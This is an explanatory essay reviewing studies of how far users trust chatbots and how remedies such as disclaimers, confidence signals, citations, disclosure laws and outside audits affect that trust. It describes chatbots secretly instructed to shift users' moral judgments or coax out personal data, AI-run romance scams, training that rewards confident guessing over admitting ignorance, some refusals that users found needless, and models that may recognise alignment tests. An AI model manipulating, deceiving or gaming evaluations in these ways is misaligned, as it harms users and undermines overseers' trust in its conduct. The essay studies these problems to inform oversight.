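Users seldom have the records that OpenAI's testers had, but they are still the first people who can notice that an answer is false or that an agent has done something it shouldn't. They also oversee AI indirectly by voting between replies, because developers use those votes to rank and train models. Misplaced trust can weaken both kinds of oversight, and anyone who wants to deceive people with a chatbot can exploit it.

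### Do trusting users check less?

In the experiment reported in *The Decision to Verify*, a browser extension recorded which pages 199 people opened while they answered six multiple-choice questions. A chatbot's answer to each question was already on the screen, and about half of these answers were wrong. One question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The chatbot named either the Champawat tigress, which is correct, or the Anopheles mosquito. Some participants saw neutral answers, while others saw the same answers with "Amazing question!" at the start, some emojis and an offer to explore the subject further.

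Participants who used the warm chatbot agreed with its wrong answers more often, but whether they checked its answers depended mainly on the person. Some checked everything because they assumed the questions were too hard for a chatbot, and others never checked. Warmth therefore seems to have affected how people judged an answer more than whether they checked it.

General trust in chatbots helped predict who checked. The researchers call this prior trust, but they measured it after the task, when people who had just noticed several of the chatbot's errors might well have reported less trust. They asked about trust in chatbots as a source of information, not about perceived integrity.

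Participants who checked with another AI tool tended to be more accurate, but those who checked with ordinary web search did not. This is weak evidence against web search in general, because the researchers picked each false answer from the most common misleading answers in the search results.

Participants almost never followed the chatbot's own links, which made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages they opened. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) describes similar behaviour in a user study of several chatbots. Participants hovered over ChatGPT's references about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time, and no other system had higher rates. Most were satisfied even with systems whose references were less accurate.

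People describe themselves as more careful than this. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 people, mostly students who used chatbots often, and 67% agreed that they double-check a chatbot's information before acting on it. Those who trusted chatbots more were no less likely to say so (the correlation between trust and checking was 0.01). Pyae concludes that checking can be a habit that has little to do with distrust.

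That is a reasonable account of some users, since someone can trust an accountant and still read the tax return before signing it. But the result is less firm than a correlation of 0.01 suggests. When Pyae left out five people who gave the same response to every item, the correlation became −0.12, which is still not statistically significant but is compatible with a modest tendency for trusting users to check less. The survey also measured each attitude with only one item, and people may not remember how often they check.

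Some users check only when an answer looks wrong. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) said, "If the answers seem strange to me, I follow my gut instinct," and 11% said they didn't verify answers at all. Checking only suspicious answers is efficient when a source's mistakes are easy to spot, but language models can write false sentences as fluently as true ones.

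Polished explanations can make misplaced trust worse. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a large experiment in which adding an explanation to an answer made people rely on the answer more, whether it was right or wrong. Visible inconsistencies in the wrong explanations were associated with less overreliance, so a clumsy false answer may be safer than a well-edited one. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports that participants accepted an AI's answers more often when a language model had written an accompanying explanation. They trusted the explanation no more than the source document, but they came to trust the AI that had produced the answers more.

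A system that is pleasant to use can also make checking seem unnecessary. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) studied an AI tool for reviewing scientific literature. The 63 users rated it highly for usability, and 22 said they would trust its summaries without checking them. People who expected to save more time were somewhat more willing to skip checking (a correlation of 0.30). These are stated opinions, and some of the 22 might have checked a summary if their own name had been on the review.

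The evidence on how users oversee an agent's actions is almost entirely users' opinions. In Pyae's survey, 67% of users preferred to approve a chatbot's actions before it did anything automatically. Approval protects them only if they examine what they are approving, and none of these studies tested whether they do.

### What users' votes reward

Choosing between replies is easier than checking them. On Chatbot Arena, a website later renamed LMArena, people type a request, see replies from two unnamed models and pick the better one or declare a tie. Developers can use votes like these to train a model to write replies that win.

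*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time. Technical refusals, which cited a lack of information or ability, won 16%, and ethical refusals won 8%. Ethical refusals won only 4% of their comparisons with ordinary answers.

Pasch suggests that users may find ethical refusals moralising or patronising. The votes can't confirm this, because the category includes replies that give no moral reason. One of Pasch's examples, a reply to a question about hacking, is "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request," which is a bare refusal in the terms used earlier. The penalty therefore applies to declining on grounds of safety or propriety, however the model words it. The votes also record only which reply people preferred, not whether they thought either system honest.

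Wording did make some difference. Ethical refusals that were one standard deviation longer had a win rate 9 points higher. Longer refusals have more room for reasons and alternatives, but people may just like longer replies.

Some of the penalty is probably deserved. OpenAI's moderation tool, which labels harmful text, found nothing wrong with 70% of the requests that models had refused on ethical grounds. These included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Votes against such refusals tell developers something useful. But refusals of the requests that the tool did flag won only 11% of the time, compared with 7% for the rest. (Pasch also breaks the results down by type of harm, but the published figures for sexual and violent content are identical, which suggests an error.)

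User votes on chatbot responses are biased because the person who votes is the person who made the request. If someone asks for a message that will frighten an ex-partner, the ex-partner doesn't get a vote. Users' preferences are good evidence of what they want from a chatbot, but much weaker evidence of what it should do when their requests would harm other people.

Developers also increasingly use AI models as judges, and the models' judgments differ from people's. In a follow-up study, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same comparisons.

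| Judge | Type of refusal | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Ethical | 8% | 51% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | Ethical | 31% | 50% | 19% |
| Llama 3 70B | Ethical | 27% | 58% | 15% |
| Users | Technical | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | Technical | 27% | 59% | 14% |
| Llama 3 70B | Technical | 24% | 66% | 9% |

The win rate for ethical refusals rose from 8% with users to 31% with GPT-4o, but their loss rate stayed about the same. The AI judges declared far fewer ties for every kind of reply, which alone would raise win rates. However, under GPT-4o, nearly all the former ties for ethical refusals became wins, while those for technical refusals split about evenly between wins and losses. Llama judged both kinds more harshly but also favoured ethical refusals over technical ones, whereas users preferred technical refusals.

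Pasch suggests that the AI judges favour refusals that fit their own safety training, though the study didn't test the cause. Training a model on these judges' decisions would make it refuse more readily than training it on users' votes. Neither the decisions nor the votes establish whether a particular refusal was right.

### How votes can reward guessing

Honest admissions of ignorance may suffer in the same way. Suppose users ask a model 100 questions about when small local bridges opened, and its best guess has a 25% chance of being right each time (these numbers are invented). The model can either say "I don't know" or confidently state a year, and raters choose between the two replies.

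Suppose raters compare 100 guessed years, 25 of them correct, with the answer "I don't know". They don't look anything up, but a third of the 75 false years strike them as wrong, and in those 25 cases they prefer "I don't know". They prefer the guess in the other 75. Training on these preferences teaches the model to guess, and a model that always guesses gives 75 false answers where an honest one would have given none.

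If the raters checked every year, guessing would win only 25 comparisons, and the same training would teach the model to admit ignorance. In general, if raters spot a share *c* of the false answers, the number of wins for guessing is:

25 + 75 × (1 − *c*)

This falls below 50 only when *c* is more than two thirds. Raters therefore have to catch most of the errors, and people who seldom open a source are unlikely to do that.

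A friendly manner could favor guessing even more. If a warm tone made raters spot only a fifth of the false years, guessing would win 85 comparisons. Users would then get a warmer model that always had an answer, and they might reasonably take both the warmth and the ready answers as good signs. Individual users' habits would therefore affect the model everyone else gets.

User votes and experimental results fit parts of this account. Technical refusals won only 13% of the time against ordinary answers in Pasch's Chatbot Arena data, and participants in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. But the Arena data don't show how many of the winning answers were false, and many technical refusals concern live information, such as today's gold price, rather than gaps in knowledge. Developers can also break the loop by scoring some answers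 against known facts, though this is easier for a bridge's opening date than for marriage advice.

### Good manners and bad aims

In the cases discussed so far, nobody intended any harm. But whoever controls a chatbot can deliberately make it polite while it works against the user, and several experiments suggest that users would not notice much.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, recruited 53 people, mostly young adults, at the University of Hong Kong. Participants read short scenes, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, and rated how immoral the behaviour was on a nine-point scale. They then discussed four scenes with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings. The chatbot argued for leniency if a participant had rated the act above the midpoint, and for strictness if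 they had rated it below. For four other scenes, a control chatbot talked about non-moral matters.

| What the chatbot was trying to do | Average rating before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the judgment stricter (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Make the judgment more lenient (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Nothing (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likable and convincing as the control. Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of the manipulation. That goes a little beyond the evidence, since someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing for a position and still like it. The ratings do show that how much participants liked a chatbot didn't indicate whether it was manipulating them. The researchers didn't measure perceived integrity, so the study can't show whether participants thought the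 chatbot was honest.

The design makes the size of the effect hard to judge. People who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more moderate one next time, by chance. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, so chance would have moved the ratings in the same direction. In the control conversations, high and low ratings would have drifted in opposite directions and roughly cancelled out in the average. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but choosing the direction at random for each scene would have been more convincing.

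The title's "moral values" is also a broad term for ratings of a few scenes. Participants' views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers changed much less consistently. The study included no human persuader, so it did not test Teng and colleagues' suggestion that AI persuasion may last longer than influence from other people. Even so, a shift that lasts two weeks after a short conversation is worth taking seriously, particularly when the chatbot could push the same person towards strictness on one matter and leniency on another.

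Manners can also help a chatbot collect personal information. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to an ordinary chatbot or to one of three kinds designed to collect personal details. One asked bluntly, another offered help before asking, and the third was sympathetic and supportive.

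All three kinds of chatbot obtained more personal information than the ordinary one. More than 90% of the people who talked to them disclosed some, compared with 24% of people who received a voluntary form instead. The most common details were fairly harmless, such as age, hobbies and country, but some people mentioned their health or income.

The supportive chatbots obtained less information than the other two kinds, so Zhan and colleagues' description of this approach as the most effective needs some qualification. Its advantage was that it aroused less suspicion. Participants trusted the supportive chatbots about as much as the ordinary one and found their questions about as relevant. They were also less likely to lie to the supportive chatbots than to the other two kinds. The researchers confirmed that 40 participants had given false details. Of these, 33 had talked to the blunt chatbots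 or the ones that offered help first, and four had talked to a supportive one.

People evidently have some defences. When a chatbot asked for too much too openly, many participants noticed and made things up. That defence failed when the chatbot was sympathetic, although its purpose was the same. One participant said the conversation "made me feel comfortable enough to share more information". The study measured trust and perceived privacy risk, not integrity, but users with well-calibrated trust would have trusted a chatbot less if it was working against them.

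Targets of fraud may not know they are talking to an AI. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied scams in which criminals befriend or court someone online for weeks before taking their money. For a week, 22 volunteers messaged two partners they believed were human, though one was an AI. Each partner then asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, and 46% agreed to the AI's request, compared with 18% to the human's.

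Participants reported more emotional trust in the AI and felt more connected to it, but they didn't rate it as significantly more dependable. This again suggests that warmth affects some parts of trust more than others. One participant called the AI "a very good listener" and said it made them feel "heard and understood".

The sample was tiny, with roughly ten people complying with the AI's request and four with the human's. The AI also recommended a productivity tool while the human partners recommended a puzzle game, and some volunteers may have found the productivity tool more useful. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced criminals. Because the volunteers thought the AI was a person, the experiment shows how well an AI can imitate trustworthy manners rather than how people judge a system they know is artificial.

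Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 people from inside scam operations between late 2024 and 2025, and all of them said that ChatGPT was part of their daily work. The three automatic filters that the researchers tested flagged none of the scam conversations, probably because friendly messages contain nothing harmful when read one at a time. Victims face the same difficulty as the filters, because the evidence of bad intent lies outside the polite text in front of them.

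### Leaving after a refusal

Users can also trust a system too little. Someone who takes a refusal as contempt, or as proof that the company behind it is hypocritical, may look for a chatbot that refuses less. If that chatbot also has weaker safeguards, the user's judgment of the first one's character will have made misuse easier.

*User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025), a paper from the London School of Economics, estimates how refusals affect competition between models. It uses votes from LMArena to build a discrete choice model, a statistical model of how people choose among options based on what each offers. The analysis covers both whether users make risky requests and which reply they prefer, given that a language model may refuse. The paper estimates that proprietary models give better answers and hold larger market shares but refuse more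 often, which leaves room for weaker open-source models to compete for the risky requests.

An invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose users prefer a strong model's answer to a weak model's 80% of the time when both answer. The strong model refuses 60% of risky requests and the weak one refuses 20%, independently of each other. Users always prefer an answer to a refusal, and they choose at random if both refuse. The strong model then wins about 40% of comparisons on risky requests, half of what it wins when both answer. If the weak model also refused 60%, the strong model would win about 55%.

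Kireyev and Vitorino similarly conclude that requiring every model to follow the same moderation policy could strengthen proprietary models and reduce competition. Regulators would have to weigh that drawback against the harm that less guarded models allow.

The study's market shares come from a model of votes between paired replies, so the study can't show that anyone has switched services. A person can vote for the less guarded reply and keep using their usual service. Habit, price and an employer's choice of software affect what real customers use, but they play no part in these votes. The votes also don't show what anyone thought of the model that refused.

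Evidence from real conversations comes closer to showing that people leave after a refusal. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, relied on the fact that a model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse one user and grant another the same request. In one pair of conversations, two people asked the model Vicuna-13b for the same violent speech in a gangster's voice. The person it refused stopped there, while the other got the speech and carried on.

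Kireyev compared many such conversations, adjusting for the content and riskiness of the requests. In seven of 13 samples, each covering one model and one group of conversations, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six samples showed no clear effect. For GPT-4, the drop shrank from 17 points in the March 2023 version to 10 in the January 2024 version.

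Someone who ends a conversation may have switched to a rival model, but may also have opened a search engine or thought better of the idea. Other users stayed to argue. In a sample of risky conversations with GPT-3.5, 78% of the messages that people wrote after a refusal repeated or escalated the request. The data come from older models and from websites popular with enthusiasts and testers, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary customers today.

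A refusal's style may affect how many people leave. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4, short refusals reduced the chance of another message by about 17 percentage points and long ones by about 10. Kireyev didn't test whether length caused the difference, and long refusals may have gone to different requests. If wording does matter, considerate refusals could help by keeping people with a more guarded model.

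## What helps users judge an AI by its conduct and not its manners?

A remedy for misplaced trust works if people rely on a chatbot when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong. Making people trust it less is easier, but someone who rejects everything a chatbot writes also loses its correct answers. To test a remedy, researchers have to show people both correct and incorrect outputs and check whether the remedy reduces their reliance only on the incorrect ones.

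Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions, half of them correctly, and its developer adds a warning to every answer (the numbers are invented).

| | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers the user accepts (out of 50) | 40 | 30 |
| False answers the user accepts (out of 50) | 30 | 20 |
| Good decisions (out of 100) | 60 | 60 |

A good decision means accepting a correct answer or rejecting a false one. The warning leads the user to reject ten more false answers but also ten more correct ones, so the number of good decisions stays the same. A researcher who tested only the false answers would see reliance fall by a third and might call the warning a success. If the chatbot were right 90% of the time and the warning had the same effect on each kind of answer, good decisions would fall from 76 to 60.

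This count gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. But when the question is about a drug dose, accepting one false answer may be worse than rejecting ten correct ones. A warning that makes people rely less on every answer, correct or not, could therefore still be worthwhile, because it would make them safer even though it wouldn't help them judge the chatbot better.

### Warnings

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, ran this kind of test with 400 people. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered each question alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o, which was good about half the time. One group saw the plain advice. The others saw it with a disclaimer asking them to check it, with the model's least certain words highlighted in red,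 or with the final answer left out so they had to work it out from the reasoning.

On the logic questions, participants were right 36% of the time alone and 46% with the model's advice. They would have reached 62% if they had chosen the right answer whenever either they or the model had it. They therefore got about 40% of the possible improvement.

Only the disclaimer significantly improved people's choices about when to rely on the advice, and only on the logic questions. No remedy helped with the jars. On the logic questions, the other two remedies made people less likely to follow bad advice, but they seemed to make people less likely to follow good advice too.

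Bo and colleagues scored these choices by dividing the rate at which people followed good advice by the rate at which they followed bad advice. This ratio can rise even when a warning achieves nothing, as in the invented example, where it goes from 1.33 to 1.5. The disclaimer's result is more convincing because people who saw it followed more good advice and less bad advice. But it was one success among several comparisons, so it needs repeating.

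The disclaimer required almost no effort from users. Leaving out the answer made people spend significantly longer on the advice, and highlighting made them think less of the advice. Bo and colleagues doubt that a fixed disclaimer would keep working, because people learn to ignore a warning that appears every time. The disclaimer may be most useful to new or occasional users.

A more general disclaimer had little effect in a German experiment published in 2026. The 508 participants read a chat about nanoparticles in sunscreen, and half first saw a notice that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its information might be poor. The notice did not significantly change how credible they found the information or how trustworthy they rated the chatbot on a scale that combined expertise, benevolence and integrity. More than half the participants failed a question about what they had been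 told of the chatbot's sources, but excluding them from the analysis made no real difference.

The two experiments are less contradictory than they look, because the German participants saw the notice once and then rated someone else's chat, while Bo and colleagues attached the disclaimer to each piece of advice and recorded how people used that advice. The sunscreen chat also contained only correct information, so any loss of trust would have meant doubting something true, and the experiment couldn't have shown whether the notice helped people spot false information.

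### Expressions of doubt

A chatbot can also warn users about particular answers. In the search engine experiment mentioned earlier, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...". According to the summary in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), people relied less on incorrect answers with these phrases, but the effect depended on the wording.

If a model adds "I'm not sure" to everything, the phrase is just a more personal disclaimer. It doesn't help users tell which answers are less reliable, and they might mistake the modest tone for honesty.

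Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested newer designs on 5,151 chatbot users in the United States. Each participant saw a screenshot of one answer about caring for a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, and the wrong one about the drug gave a starting dose five times too high. Many answers came with a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, percentage or sentence, and the researchers varied the confidence independently of whether the answer was right.

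Participants who saw a sign of confidence rated the accuracy of answers at 3.77 out of 5 on average when the sign showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. They also gave correct answers 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the sign affected their judgment about as much as whether the answer was correct, and neither had much effect. Inaccurate signs would have misled users about as much as accurate ones would have helped them.

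Part of the problem is that people disagree on what "confidence" means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, who described it as the chance that the answer was correct, or the share of the answer that was correct. One person took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked the answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Most of the eight preferred percentages to labels, but percentages produced slightly less trust in the experiment.

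Giving users more detail about an AI's uncertainty can backfire. In an experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking the uncertainty of individual words made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at detecting errors. Another format, which showed uncertainty about the relations in an answer, led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches because they relied on the AI's own account of its uncertainty.

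### Track records and sources

In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the effects of the signs disappeared as soon as participants learned whether the answer was right. Among those who had seen a sign of confidence, trust rose 0.45 points on a five-point scale after a correct answer and fell 1.42 after a wrong one. People evidently care a great deal about a system's record once they can see it.

Users may also overreact to a single answer, which is weak evidence of reliability. A chatbot that is right nine times in ten will still be wrong on some users' first question. A record of many answers, broken down by subject, would be better evidence. It could show a user that a chatbot handles spreadsheet formulas well and tenancy law badly, though not which of its answers on tenancy law were wrong. None of these experiments gave people such a record, so its effect on calibration and how long that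 effect would last are unknown. Developers would also have to update the figures whenever they changed the model.

Links to sources let users check an answer, but they can also make users trust an answer that the sources don't support. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) gave people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations raised trust even when the researchers had chosen them at random. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less. They may have seen that some of the links were irrelevant, or they may have checked because they were already suspicious.

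*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* describes a study in which explanations raised people's trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while sources encouraged them to accept correct suggestions and reject incorrect ones. Warren and colleagues cite work in which people who verified the sources became better at deciding when to rely on the AI but still relied on it too much.

The benefit therefore goes mainly to people who open the links, and the recordings of users' behaviour described in the previous section suggest that few do. In Warren and colleagues' separate survey of 1,000 users, about 95% said they checked answers at least some of the time, though they may not have checked often. Opening a source takes time, and one interviewee admitted skipping it when rushed. Several interviewees wanted the relevant passage quoted beside the claim it supports, which would make checking quicker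 as long as the quotation was genuine.

### Plainer chatbots and better-informed users

Evidence is mixed on whether making a chatbot less human-like stops people judging it by its manners. A neutral tone reduced agreement with wrong answers in *The Decision to Verify*, but it made flattery more convincing in one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Machine-like wording can also reassure people.

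In a second experiment by the German team, with 1,059 people, the same sunscreen information seemed more objective when it appeared gradually, with typing indicators, than when it appeared all at once. Showing text all at once would remove this irrelevant cue with little downside. Removing warmth would have a bigger downside, particularly for users in distress. Nobody has shown that either change has a lasting effect on how well users calibrate their trust.

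Teaching users how developers train models to speak would change what people infer from a chatbot's warmth without making it less warm. In the experiments with John, readers discounted an apology written with AI, which gives some reason for optimism. A lesson could explain that a chatbot's apology takes no more effort than any other sentence. It would need to stop users treating courtesy as evidence of honesty without persuading them that polite systems are dishonest.

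Existing research on education doesn't test such a lesson. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that students with more programming knowledge were better at accepting good advice from an AI and rejecting bad advice. But programming knowledge helps people check code and may not help them judge a chatbot's character. The students could also partly recognise their own overreliance (a correlation of 0.36), and teachers could build on that awareness. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) argues that people who know more about AI don't use it less but put more of their effort into checking. Both papers compare students with one another, so they can't show that a course would produce the same habits or that the habits would last.

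### Evidence from outside testers

These remedies help users judge answers, but none of the experiments measured whether people became better at judging a system's honesty. To judge honesty, an ordinary user mostly has to depend on people who have observed the system's conduct. Mayer and colleagues listed credible reports among the influences on perceived integrity, and outside audits are the closest equivalent for AI.

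In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. Misalignment here means pursuing aims that a model's developers did not intend. In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

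The review is therefore about what the models can do more than about their character. A model that is unable to do serious harm is low-risk even if its character is bad. News of an audit can easily omit this distinction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, fairly summarised the review in a heading as "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low", but someone who remembered only the second half might think the review had found the models to be of good character.

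Users also need to know how independent an audit was. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight", and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

METR had much more access for a later assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but the public could see less of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust, so they depended more on METR's integrity.

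One reason to credit METR is that it doesn't simply endorse what Anthropic says. Users would learn little from an auditor that approved of everything, just as they learn little from a chatbot that apologises after every complaint. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

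Even independent auditors have few good tools for judging an AI's conduct. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on a published alignment test, it is hard to tell whether training has improved its conduct or only taught it to pass the test. Anthropic's report also lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If a model recognises a test, its good behaviour there could be as poor a guide to its conduct elsewhere as its manners are.

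These audits also concern catastrophes, while most users want to know about more ordinary things, such as whether a chatbot will flatter them or misreport what it did with their files. Tests of whether a model's actions match its words, and whether it keeps to a correct answer under pressure, are more useful for this. A user should check that the result applies to the version they have, since companies often change their models.

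### Laws that require disclosure

Some laws now require companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems that inform people of this, unless it is already obvious, and set August 2, 2026 as the duty's starting date. Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to notify users that they are talking to an AI, including every three hours during a long conversation. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could think it was human.

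People have a good claim to know when a reply comes from an AI, whether or not knowing improves their judgment, and there is little evidence that it does. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, an AI label lowered moral trust but not the reply's influence. In the second German experiment, participants who believed the sunscreen information came from a chatbot rated the source's trustworthiness at 5.11 out of 7, compared with 5.64 for those who believed it came from a scientist. Both groups read the same correct text, so the lower rating doesn't show that participants judged the source more accurately.

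Neither experiment tested whether disclosure helps people tell correct answers from false ones. A notice that applies equally to every answer seems unlikely to help, particularly for ChatGPT users who already know they are using an AI. Disclosure could do more for people who think they are talking to a human, such as the targets of online romance scams, but scammers have no reason to obey the law.
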